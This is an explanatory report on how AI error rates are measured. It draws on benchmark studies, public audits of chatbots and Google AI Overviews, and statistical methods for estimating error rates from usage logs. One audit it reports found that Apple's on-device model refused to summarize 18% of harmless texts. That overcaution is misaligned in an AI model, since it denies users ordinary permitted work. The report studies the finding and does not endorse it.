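When Hua and colleagues added an instruction to ask questions first, none of the 12 first responses gave home-treatment advice. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medicines, which was the decisive information. The experiment was small, used no real patients and didn't measure how often the final advice was wrong, so it doesn't show how far the gap in the Oxford study has changed.

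A model can also fail to detect that it needs more information. Sivanathan and colleagues, several of whom work at the company Atman Labs, describe a test with 1,000 simulated consultations about headaches. Models detected that they couldn't yet decide in 5.2% of cases when the patient's history was complete, and in only 13.8% when it was 20% complete.

Medical studies can miss this weakness if they leave out unclear cases. In one study of an autonomous primary care system, the system's leading diagnosis agreed with the clinician's in 96.3% of the cases where its confidence passed a threshold. That headline figure excludes the cases below the threshold, where the two agreed 87.0% of the time and so disagreed more than three times as often.

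Outside medicine, working with a person can either raise or lower the error rate. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared people and models on 396 multiple-choice MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants could chat however they liked with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and they earned a small bonus for each right answer. Each model also answered every question 50 times without a user. The table shows how accuracy on individual questions changed when a person was involved.

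| | Lower accuracy with a user | Higher accuracy with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% of questions | 15% of questions |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% of questions | 44% of questions |

People could catch some of Llama's mistakes, but GPT-4o made fewer for them to catch. When the models answered questions alone, GPT-4o was on average 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. The difference shrank to 9 points when people used the models from the start, and to 5 points when people tried the question themselves before using a model.

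Only 34% of the conversations followed the pattern of a benchmark, in which the user asks nearly the original question and submits the model's answer. Chang and colleagues examined questions that GPT-4o always got right on its own but that people working with it got wrong. The model gave the right answer in just 36% of these conversations, so in most of them the user had no right answer to accept or reject. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%. People often asked a related but ambiguous question, for instance by leaving out a number that the problem needed.

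*ChatBench* supports the Oxford finding that a model's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well people do with it. But the models helped people more in this study than in the Oxford one. Among people who tried a question before using a model, using it corrected 54% of their wrong answers and made only 10% of their right answers wrong. Participants could copy the whole question into the chat, which is much easier than choosing which symptoms to mention, as people in the Oxford study had to.

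In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people working with a model did better than the model alone, even when the model could search a collection of documents. The smaller models gained most, and people did as well with a model of 8 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) as with one of 70 billion.

A stronger model doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between testing and use. It makes fewer errors for people to correct, and a badly worded question can still cause an error it would otherwise have avoided. Prompting users for missing details could narrow the gap, even if the model has no more knowledge than its predecessor.

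### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough

Many programming benchmarks count a model's code as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. But code can pass the tests and still break something they don't cover, or be so hard to read that the project's maintainers reject it. Because maintainers judge code by more than the tests, the same model can do worse in use than on a benchmark, even when the task is the same.

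In March 2026, METR published a direct comparison of the two standards. It asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes that models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each change and explained each rejection.

Maintainers can reject good code too, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved 68% of these, and METR divided the models' approval rates by that figure. A raw approval rate of 34%, for example, would be adjusted to 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' changes that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests.

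Code that isn't ready to use can still save a developer time. In a 2025 study, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real projects. Its code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to use as it stood. METR estimated that a developer would need another 20 to 30 minutes to finish the code that passed, about a third of the time the whole task would take. Whether users count such code as an error can depend on whether they want finished code or a first draft.

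The maintainers in the larger study also judged each model's first attempt. A programmer can normally revise a change after a reviewer objects, and so can a coding agent. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. The study is better evidence of how much work remains after a model passes the tests.

Newer models scored higher on the automatic tests and won approval from maintainers more often, but METR found no sign that the gap between the two was closing. It estimates that maintainer approval was rising more slowly than test scores, by roughly 10 percentage points a year, though that trend is uncertain. The study tested models from 2024 and 2025, so the result may not hold for the much stronger coding agents of late 2026.

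Automatic tests can also reject code that works. When OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, it found that at least 59% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI chose problems that a model had trouble with, so they are not typical of the benchmark. Still, the same benchmark can overstate how often a model's code fails to work and understate problems with the code's quality.

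### Faster settings and different products

Developers often test models at settings that most people don't use. Letting a model reason for longer usually makes it slower and more expensive, so a company may offer less reasoning by default. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) states that OpenAI runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to find the limit of what a model can do. For safety tests, the company uses the lowest settings available in the product, because those settings reflect the vast majority of use.

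A company that wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon should test it at the settings where it performs best. But someone who used a capability score to predict errors in ordinary chats would probably expect too few. The gap between test and use comes from the model's set-up, so releasing a stronger model does not remove it if the developer keeps testing at settings that few people use.

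The model that people get can also depend on what they pay. In August 2026, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, with a slider for reasoning effort. Free users got the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna by default. On HealthBench Professional, the updated Sol scored 54.0 and Luna scored 44.1.

OpenAI found that Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on prompts typical of fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, while Luna made roughly 30% fewer. Luna's error rate on these prompts was therefore about 1.75 times Sol's (0.70 / 0.40). On difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, both made about 60% fewer errors. A free user who looked only at Sol's results would underestimate their own error rate on the fact-heavy prompts, but not by much on the medical, legal and financial ones.

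More reasoning doesn't always make a large difference. *CLASHarness* (2026) tests conflicts between agents that operate computers. Claude Opus 5 passed 25.2% of its tasks at high reasoning effort, 25.3% at medium and 23.5% at low. Each result has an uncertainty of nearly 2 percentage points, so the differences could be due to chance. The low-effort run cost about 30% less than the high-effort run.

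The software around a model, called a harness, sometimes makes little difference. The harness mattered a lot for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found almost no effect for Claude Opus 5 on 45 difficult coding tasks. The model solved between 34 and 37 of them in four versions of the Claude Code set-up, including a year-old release and one without file-editing tools. With so few tasks, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. To measure a particular product's error rate, a tester still has to run the model as that product does.

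*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) did this for the small language model that runs on Apple's devices. Apple lets other companies' developers build apps with a general version of this model, which has about 3 billion parameters. Apple's technical report includes results for versions with extra components for particular tasks, such as summarizing, but those developers can't use these versions. The audit tested only the general version, through the same public software that app developers use.

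The researchers asked Apple's model 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about something that doesn't exist. It answered 69% of them as if the premise were true, compared with 7% to 26% for three other small models, and declined or challenged the premise in the other 31%. Apple's model declined only 0.7% of 150 similar questions that had real answers, so the false premises seem to have caused the errors, rather than a general tendency to answer or refuse.

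Apple's model also refused to summarize 57 of 310 harmless texts, or 18%, while the other three models refused none. Apple's more permissive setting made almost no difference. Yet when the researchers used another language model to judge whether the summaries stuck to the source text, Apple's model did best, with 86% passing. An app developer would therefore find the model answering some questions it should challenge and refusing some work it could do well.

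These rates don't show how often users of apps on Apple's devices encounter errors. The questions with false premises were deliberately written to mislead the model, and the researchers tested one model at one time without recording which version of the operating system it ran on. They also couldn't test Apple's specialized versions, so the audit doesn't measure how much better those would have done. But it does show that developers can't assume the published results apply to the version they can use.

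Developers can reduce these errors by changing the set-up. Pandey and colleagues had the model answer each question five times and withhold a final answer when its responses disagreed too much. On 76 questions with false premises, confident made-up answers fell from 75% to 3%. On ordinary factual questions, the share of answers that were right rose from 43% to 83%, but the model then answered only 28% of the questions.

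## What do complaints and outside audits show?

Outside auditors test chatbots and AI search summaries as the public gets them, with the usual instructions, tools and settings, which removes some of the differences between a developer's test and ordinary use. But auditors choose the questions and decide what counts as an error, and those decisions can affect the error rate more than the choice of product does. Audits published in 2026 reported failure rates from 9% to 90%, while OpenAI found major errors in 4.8% of GPT-5's responses to typical ChatGPT prompts. Complaints come from ordinary use, but they don't show how many responses were right.

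### Five audits and what they counted

Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) covers questions about pensions, tax, debt and savings. Saturn is a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers. Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims against evidence, asked chatbots about shopping. The News International reports the results in *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026). For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to chatbots every day for ten weeks. The AI startup Oumi tested AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results, for The New York Times. The table compares these four audits with Forum AI's study of news answers.

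| Auditor | Questions | Products | What counted as an error | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum AI | More than 3,100 about the news | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | Any factual error in an answer | Forum AI | Nearly 36% of answers about elections |
| Saturn | 121 about money, each asked five times | 17 current models, free and paid | Any required figure, rule, warning or deadline missing or wrong | Saturn's own team | 57% of answers |
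| Product.ai | 220 about shopping, each asked five times | Free and paid ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity | A repeatable conflict over a detail that is easy to check | Product.ai | 86% of questions |
| Full Fact | 22 about facts and civic topics, asked daily | Several leading chatbots | Failings on five criteria, including accuracy and consistency | Full Fact's staff, by hand | Mixed |
| Oumi | 4,326 from SimpleQA | AI Overviews running on Gemini 3 | A wrong answer to the question asked | A language model | 9% of overviews |

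Forum AI's audit shows how much an error rate can depend on what counts as an error. Bloomberg Government reports that 90% of the chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but just under 36% contained a factual error. So more than half of the answers failed without containing a factual error. Bias and poor sources are real faults, but a reader who took 90% as the share of false answers would overstate that share by a factor of about 2.5.

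Saturn's 57% also includes many answers with nothing false in them. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, explains that an answer passed only if it contained every required item. If an answer needs ten items, and each has an independent 95% chance of being present and correct, it will pass about 60% of the time. This rule may be why the models failed 46% of the easiest questions, which covered general financial knowledge and needed no calculation.

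More than half of the failures were omissions. In 18.4% of failures the model left out a required figure, limit or deadline, and in another 37.1% the answer was incomplete in some other way. Made-up rules accounted for 6.1% of failures and outdated guidance for 2.3%, together about 5% of all answers. If Saturn sorted each failure by its main fault, between 5% and 25% of answers failed mainly because of something false, depending on how many of the remaining failures were of that kind. Counting omissions as failures is useful to someone who plans to act on a single answer, because a missing deadline can cost them money, but it is less useful for predicting how often a chatbot will state something untrue.

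The 57% is also an average over 17 models, which people don't use equally. A person's failure rate depends mainly on which model they use and how hard their questions are. The free models failed 63% of the time and the paid ones 49%. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest failure rate, 39%, and the free Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest, 82%. On the hardest questions, which combined several tax rules with precise figures, the average failure rate was 88%.

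Product.ai's 86% is even further from the error rate that one shopper would meet. It is the share of questions that produced a conflict, and each question went to free and paid versions of four chatbots, five times each, for about 40 responses. Suppose each of the eight versions has an independent 22% chance of getting some detail wrong on a given question. At least one version will then be wrong on

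1 − 0.78⁸ ≈ 86%

of questions, and the versions that got the detail right will contradict it. The published 86% is therefore compatible with an error rate of about a fifth for someone who uses a single chatbot. Adding more chatbots to the study would push the share of questions with a conflict towards 100%, even if every one of them were as accurate as before.

Counting conflicts can also miss errors. If all the chatbots repeat the same outdated price, they agree with each other and are all wrong.

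The same study has figures more relevant to shoppers. Of the 913 prices that Product.ai could check, 85% matched the current listing, and the wrong ones were off by a median of $300. The rate of what the company calls costly errors ranged from 14% for the paid version of Perplexity to 56% for the free version of Gemini. Product.ai has a commercial interest in showing that shoppers need claims checked, and Saturn has one in showing that people need advisers who use specialist software. These interests may help explain why the companies led with 86% and 57%, though they don't make the measurements wrong.

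### How far an audit's questions reach

Asking each question many times makes an audit look bigger than it is. Saturn assessed more than 10,000 responses to only 121 questions. The repeats give a precise failure rate for those questions but add little information about others on the same subject. With so few questions, the margin of error for financial questions in general could be as large as 9 percentage points either way. In Full Fact's audit, one question that a chatbot always got wrong would add 4.5 percentage points to its error rate.

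Repeating questions is still the right way to test whether a chatbot is consistent, which was one of Full Fact's aims. The charity found that models answered many of its questions reliably, and that none repeated the central falsehoods behind its more sensitive ones. But chatbots sometimes gave an old policy or figure as the current one, or presented a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Knowing about these specific errors is more useful to someone in Scotland checking their entitlements than knowing an average error rate.

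The choice of questions can also make a chatbot look good. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The stories were already known to be false, so fact-checks may have been easy to find, and claims that nobody has checked yet could be a harder test.

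Error rates can also depend on language. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit of six chatbots on news from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. Nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia ranked first. The audit links a gap in performance on Hindi news to this reliance on English-language sources, which may give different figures from local ones. An error rate measured in English could therefore be too low for people who ask in Hindi.

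Results vary as widely in medical audits as in the others. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reports that a fifth of the answers from five chatbots were "highly problematic". AJMC (2026) describes a pilot study in which the best of six chatbots got only 27.7% of colorectal cancer questions right, but the researchers had told the chatbots not to explain their reasoning. Few patients would give that instruction, so the result is a poor guide to the answers patients get.

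Auditors can make a test more representative by basing its questions on what people look up. The British consumer organization Which? used search trends to choose 15 common personal finance questions, then put them to the free versions of five AI tools. This better matches the subjects people care about, but 15 questions are far too few for a precise error rate, and people may ask a chatbot different things from what they type into a search engine.

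### The dispute over Google's AI Overviews

Oumi tested Google's AI overviews with the SimpleQA questions in October 2025, when the overviews ran on Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved them to Gemini 3. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the overviews were right 85% of the time in the first test and 91% in the second. Google objected that the questions don't resemble real searches. OpenAI built SimpleQA mostly from questions that its own models had got wrong.

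The article also estimated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. This calculation assumes that every search produces an overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days and got an overview for 13.7% of them. If that share held for all searches and the 9% error rate is right, the total would be about 7 million wrong overviews an hour.

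One of Google's two complaints about the 9% error rate was that SimpleQA itself contains wrong answers. Google prefers a version that it made by checking the answers to about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that each Gemini model's scores on the two versions are within about 3 percentage points of each other. But 3 points would be a third of a 9% error rate, so mistakes in the answer key could explain a fair number of the errors, though probably not most of them.

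Oumi's grader could be mistaken as well. A language model decided whether each overview was right, and Oumi adjusted its results after people checked a small sample of the judgments. Oumi names GPT-5 as the grader in one part of its account and GPT-4 in another. It also sells tools for building models that check AI output, so it stood to gain from a striking result.

Google spokesman Ned Adriance also complained that the study "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". He is right. Few people search for the obscure facts that SimpleQA mostly covers, and a test made of questions that models have failed tends to overstate the error rate on ordinary ones. For simple factual searches, the overviews are probably wrong less than 9% of the time.

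Oumi repeated a search several times when Google showed no overview, which may also have raised the error rate. Google says it shows overviews only where it has high confidence in their quality, so some of the overviews Oumi eventually got may have been doubtful ones that a person who searched once would not have seen.

Other features of the test could make 9% too low. Oumi checked only the answer to the question, so an overview with the right date and a wrong name would count as correct. SimpleQA also leaves out much of what people use Google for, such as breaking news and recommendations. The Times article opens with Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, who asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and got an overview stating that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death. A test of settled facts wouldn't measure how often overviews get recent news wrong.

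Xu and colleagues' study comes closer to real searches because it used queries that Google lists as trending. The researchers split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages the overview cited. They found that 4.1% of claims conflicted with the cited pages and the text they could retrieve didn't address another 7.0%. In Oumi's test, by contrast, the cited sources failed to support a third of the claims.

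This threefold difference supports Google less strongly than it first appears to, because the two studies differ in method as well as in questions. Oumi compared each claim only with the specific passages that the overview linked to, whereas Xu and colleagues used the whole page, where support is easier to find. Nobody can tell from the published results how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from the questions.

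The 11% isn't an error rate for trending searches, because a cited page can be wrong and a true claim can appear beside a link that doesn't mention it. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that the overviews are almost always sound. The study found roughly 13 claims per overview. If conflicts occurred independently across claims, about 42% of overviews would contain at least one claim that conflicts with its own sources. Conflicts probably cluster in certain overviews, so the true share is probably lower.

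Google's objection is therefore a good reason not to use 9% as the error rate of AI Overviews in general, or to rely on the hourly totals calculated from it. It is a much weaker objection to the comparison between the two rounds, because both used the same kind of question and the drop from 15% to 9% is far too large to be chance with more than 4,000 searches. It also doesn't undermine Oumi's other main finding, that among correct overviews, the share whose sources didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. Google is in a much better position than any outsider to settle the matter, since it could grade a random sample of the overviews it shows.

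Even an exact error rate for the overviews wouldn't show whether they leave people better or worse informed. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that Oumi didn't test whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary search results. Websites contain mistakes too, and in the NPR test, chatbots did better than search engines at not passing on false stories uncritically.

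### Why complaints don't give an error rate

A complaint shows that an error happened, but calculating an error rate also requires the number of responses in which one could have happened. A company could receive 1,000 complaints about wrong answers in a month whether its product gave 10,000 responses or 10 billion.

People also notice only some of the errors they meet. Let p be the share of responses with an error and d the share of those errors that users notice. The error rate visible to users is then

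p × d

If N is the number of responses and r is the share of noticed errors that people report, the company will receive N × p × d × r complaints. A rise in complaints could mean that the product has got worse, but it could equally mean that more people are using it or that the company has added a button for reporting mistakes.

The visible rate can rank two products in the wrong order. If one product makes errors in 2% of its responses and users notice half of them, its visible rate is 1%. If another makes errors in 4% and users notice a fifth of them, its visible rate is 0.8%, so it looks slightly better although it is wrong twice as often.

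For the same reason, improvement can look larger than it is. Suppose a new model halves the error rate from 10% to 5%, mostly by removing obvious mistakes, so that the share of errors that users notice falls from 60% to 20%. Users would then see errors in 1% of answers instead of 6%, a sixfold improvement, although the actual error rate had only halved.

Public complaints are even more selective, because people share the failures that surprise or amuse them. Thomas Germain, co-host of a BBC technology podcast, claimed in a blog post that he had won a hot-dog-eating championship that didn't exist. A day later, Google named him first among the tech journalists known for eating hot dogs. The story shows that a single web page can make the system give a false answer, but its popularity isn't evidence of how often that happens. Google called most examples of this kind unrealistic searches. An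 overview that gets a bus timetable slightly wrong would do more harm to someone relying on it, but it wouldn't make the news.

### How often do people notice?

There is little direct evidence on how often people notice errors in everyday use, but individual cases suggest that it depends heavily on the error. Punwasi realized something was wrong because a newspaper headline about Hogan's death appeared right below the overview. Another overview in the Miami Herald's article gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. Hardly anyone who had to ask would have noticed that error.

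People mostly ask about things they don't know, so they often need another source to spot an error. AI Overviews seem to make them less likely to check one. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which the overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. Those who do click may find that the cited page doesn't settle the question. Tone doesn't help either, since the wrong answers in Saturn's test sounded as fluent and authoritative as the right ones.

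People looking for errors miss some too, as OpenAI's human checkers did. Users with no reason to suspect an error will probably miss more.

The same problem seems to occur in workplaces. Randall mentions a warning from Macabacus, which makes software for finance teams, that most finance firms have sent a client an error generated by AI. Each of those errors got past at least one person who could have stopped it. But this doesn't show what share of errors people miss, because a firm that sends thousands of documents a year is counted even if only one of them contained such an error.

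### How errors add up over many responses

Someone who uses a chatbot often will probably meet an error even if the error rate is low. If each response has an independent chance p of containing an error, the chance of at least one error in n responses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of responses contain an error, a person who gets 50 responses a week has a 64% chance of getting at least one error that week. The table shows this chance for other error rates and amounts of use. The table's highest error rate is the share of GPT-5's responses to realistic prompts that had a major error.

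| Error rate per response | 10 responses | 50 responses | 200 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 4.8% | 39% | 91% | more than 99% |

The 0.5% row also applies if the true error rate were 2% and users noticed a quarter of the errors. A person who gets 50 responses a week would have a 22% chance of noticing an error in a given week, and a 63% chance over four weeks. So most regular users could notice a chatbot's mistake within a month, even though 98% of its responses were free of errors.

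Errors aren't spread evenly among users. Suppose half of all users ask easy questions and never meet an error, while the other half meet one in 4% of responses. The average is still 2%, but the share of users who meet at least one error in 50 responses falls from 64% to about 43%. Those in the second half meet two errors a week on average and may doubt the published rate.

How often someone uses a model matters most when a single error can do harm. A person who asks a chatbot for film recommendations can ignore one bad answer in fifty. If a pharmacist relied on it for 50 dosage questions a week, the same error rate would mean about one wrong answer every week.

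### Testing new models on conversations that users flagged

Complaints are more useful for comparing models. OpenAI collects ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models flagged as containing factual errors, removes identifying details and has the new model respond to them. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra describe two measures: the share of responses with any factual error, and how often the new model repeats the error that the user flagged.

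The 37.3% reduction in false claims for GPT-5.5 Instant comes from conversations of this kind and is relative to GPT-5.3 Instant, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. Larger models also tended to do better than smaller ones. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. OpenAI found that Astra's advantage was especially large at the fastest settings, which give the model little time to reason.

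Multiplying these results would not give the total improvement since GPT-5.3, because the GPT-5.5 figure is based on claims and the later test results are based on responses. OpenAI may also have used different sets of conversations.

The two measures can move apart, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol, because a new model can avoid an old mistake and make a different one. Here is an invented example, in which the flagged error and other errors occur independently:

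| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the flagged error | 50% | 20% |
| Makes some other error | 30% | 50% |
| Makes any error | 65% | 60% |

The newer model repeats the flagged error less than half as often, but the share of its responses with any error is only 5 percentage points lower. A developer who published only the first row would make the new model look far better to users than it is.

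The comparison is informative because both models face the same difficult conversations, but it somewhat favours the newer model, as any test built from earlier models' failures does. The set also contains only conversations in which someone noticed and reported an error, so subjects on which models make mistakes that people rarely notice, such as a date that is one year out, will seldom appear in it. Counting every error in a response partly makes up for this, because the grader can find mistakes that the user overlooked, but only in conversations that someone flagged.

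Those missing conversations are also the reason the test can't give an overall error rate. If f is the share of all conversations that users flag, the overall rate is

f × (error rate on flagged conversations) + (1 − f) × (error rate on the rest)

Suppose a test uses only conversations that users flagged, which are one in a thousand, and a new model makes an error in 60% of them. Those conversations add only 0.06 percentage points to the overall error rate. The error rate on the other 999 in a thousand could be 1% or 10%, and the published result would be the same. Measuring that rate requires grading a random sample of the unflagged conversations.

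## How can an error rate be estimated from usage logs?

To estimate an error rate from usage logs, a developer first decides which responses the estimate should cover and draws a random sample of them. The developer then identifies the sampled responses that contain something to check, grades them, corrects the result for the grader's mistakes, and gives an interval for the true rate. OpenAI's estimate of 4.8% for GPT-5 came from a study that used a model as the grader, and at rates that low the correction can change the estimate completely.

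### Who and what the sample covers

Logs rarely include everyone who uses a model. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's system for analysing conversations with Claude, and the published results exclude all business customers. Temporary chats disappear from logs soon after they end. Logs can also omit people who opt out of having their data used for training. According to *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025), Anthropic's policy since September 2025 has been to keep conversations for 30 days if the user has opted out and for five years otherwise. A sample of six-month-old conversations would therefore include nobody who had opted out.

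Excluding users who opted out of training can remove different people at different companies. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compared developers' privacy policies and found that OpenAI and Microsoft offered ways to opt out, while Google and Meta gave no clear way to do so.

Conversations missing from the logs bias the estimate only if their error rate differs from that of the logged ones. If the logs omit a quarter of all traffic and show an error rate of 4%, the rate in the missing quarter would have to be 8% to bring the overall rate to 5%. A difference that large is plausible for business customers, whose tasks may be longer and more specialized.

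Researchers can test how much missing records might matter by assuming a score for them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. The developers had chosen to install a tool that publishes their sessions, and some abandoned sessions may never have reached the dataset. The average success rating was 73.2 out of 100. If missing sessions made up 10% of the total and each scored zero, the average would fall to 65.9. If they made up 30%, it would fall to 51.2.

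The developer also has to choose whether to sample responses, conversations or users. Here is an invented product with two kinds of user:

| | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 90 | 10 |
| Conversations per user | 2 | 30 |
| Responses per conversation | 2 | 6 |
| Responses with an error | 6% | 2% |

A random sample of responses would give an error rate of about 2.7%, because heavy users receive most of the responses. A random sample of conversations would show that about 11.5% contain at least one error, and a random sample of users would give an average error rate per person of 5.6%. A developer tracking the quality of its product's output needs the 2.7% figure, but the 5.6% figure better describes a typical user's experience.

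Claude may show a similar pattern, since PPC Land reported that its long-standing users succeed more often than newer ones. If the long-standing users also hold more conversations, averaging over conversations would give a higher success rate than averaging over people.

Sampling by user requires knowing which conversations belong to the same person, and public logs often don't show this. *WildChat* (2024) describes about a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT's models without needing an account and agreed to have their chats published. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which uses a later and larger version of the collection, had to treat each scrambled internet address as one user. It dropped 3,099 addresses that several people probably shared, which removed 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of those it would otherwise have kept.

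Some responses in any sample make no factual claims, and others contain claims that the grader can't settle. If 5% of responses are clearly wrong and the grader can't decide about another 10%, the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. A published rate is hard to interpret unless readers know how many responses made no factual claims and how many the grader couldn't decide about.

### How many responses to grade

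For a rate p and a margin of error m, a simple random sample needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

responses, where 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% interval. The number barely depends on the size of the log, so a sample that is large enough for a million responses is also large enough for a billion.

| Purpose | Responses to grade |
|---|---|
| Measure a 5% rate to within 1 percentage point | about 1,800 |
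| Measure a 1% rate to within 0.2 points | about 9,500 |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 4% | about 6,700 per model |
| Show that a rate is below 0.1%, if no errors turn up | about 3,000 |

The last row uses a shortcut for samples with no errors. If the true rate is p, the chance that n responses contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an upper bound with 95% confidence. Finding no errors in 300 responses shows only that the rate is probably below 1%.

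When errors are rare, a developer can save effort by grading more of the responses likely to contain them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes such a system for content that breaks a platform's rules. A model gives each item a risk score, and items with higher scores are more likely to be sampled. The system uses the score only to select items, not to grade them.

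The developer then has to undo the oversampling. Suppose a risk score marks 2% of responses as risky, and errors occur in 40% of those and in 0.1% of the rest. If the developer grades 1,000 responses from each group, about 20% of the sample will contain errors. To get the rate for all responses, it weights each group by its share of traffic:

0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.9%

A purely random sample of 2,000 responses would give a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. Oversampling cuts this to about 0.2, which would otherwise take about 8,000 responses.

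A few unexpected errors in the low-risk group could still change the estimate. The developer would expect to find one error in 1,000 responses from that group, and finding three would raise the estimate from 0.9% to 1.1%. If the developer skipped the group entirely, no weighting could account for its errors.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader's true-positive rate is the share of real errors that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of good responses that it flags by mistake. The flagged rate combines the two:

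flagged rate = true rate × true-positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models' responses. The table applies it to a grader that flags 8% of responses and catches 80% of real errors.

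| False-positive rate | True error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% |
| 2% | 7.7% |
| 4% | 5.3% |
| 7% | 1.4% |

Raising the grader's false-positive rate from 4% to 7% reduces the estimated error rate by almost three-quarters. The true-positive rate affects the estimate much less. With a false-positive rate of 4%, the estimate is 6.1% if the grader catches 70% of errors and 4.7% if it catches 90%. At that false-positive rate, 47% of this grader's flags would be false, because good responses far outnumber bad ones.

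A model used as a grader can flag many errors that aren't real. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited 606 statements that a model had flagged as hallucinations. Of these, 284 (47%) were hallucinations, 235 (39%) were the grader's mistakes, and the other 87 came from differences between sources or between versions of the guidelines. The study compared four versions of its question-answering system. Flags that appeared in all four were correct 56% of the time, compared with 26% for flags that appeared in only one.

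To estimate how many errors the grader missed, people have to check a random sample of the responses it passed, not only the ones it flagged.

The human-checked sample often limits the precision of the whole estimate. If people checked 200 good responses to measure the 4% false-positive rate, its margin of error would be about 2.7 percentage points. That uncertainty alone would put the true error rate between about 2% and 9%, and running the model on more responses wouldn't narrow that range.

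Lee and colleagues give a formula for an interval that accounts for both sources of uncertainty, and a way to choose which responses people check. In this example, the best split would be roughly nine good responses for every bad one, because the false-positive rate affects the result much more.

Developers often report the rate at which their grader agrees with people, but that rate alone isn't enough to make the correction. If a model makes errors in 5% of its responses and a grader agrees with people 95% of the time, the grader might never flag anything, which gives a measured error rate of zero. It might also catch every error and wrongly flag an equal number of good responses, which gives a measured rate of 10%.

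The correction also becomes unstable when the grader is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a grader's quality by Youden's J, its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags good and bad responses at the same rate. The correction formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies any uncertainty in the other terms.

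Fiedler tested two models as graders on questions from MMLU-Pro. One grader, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on biology answers from the model Qwen 2.5, but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Its accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote the answer.

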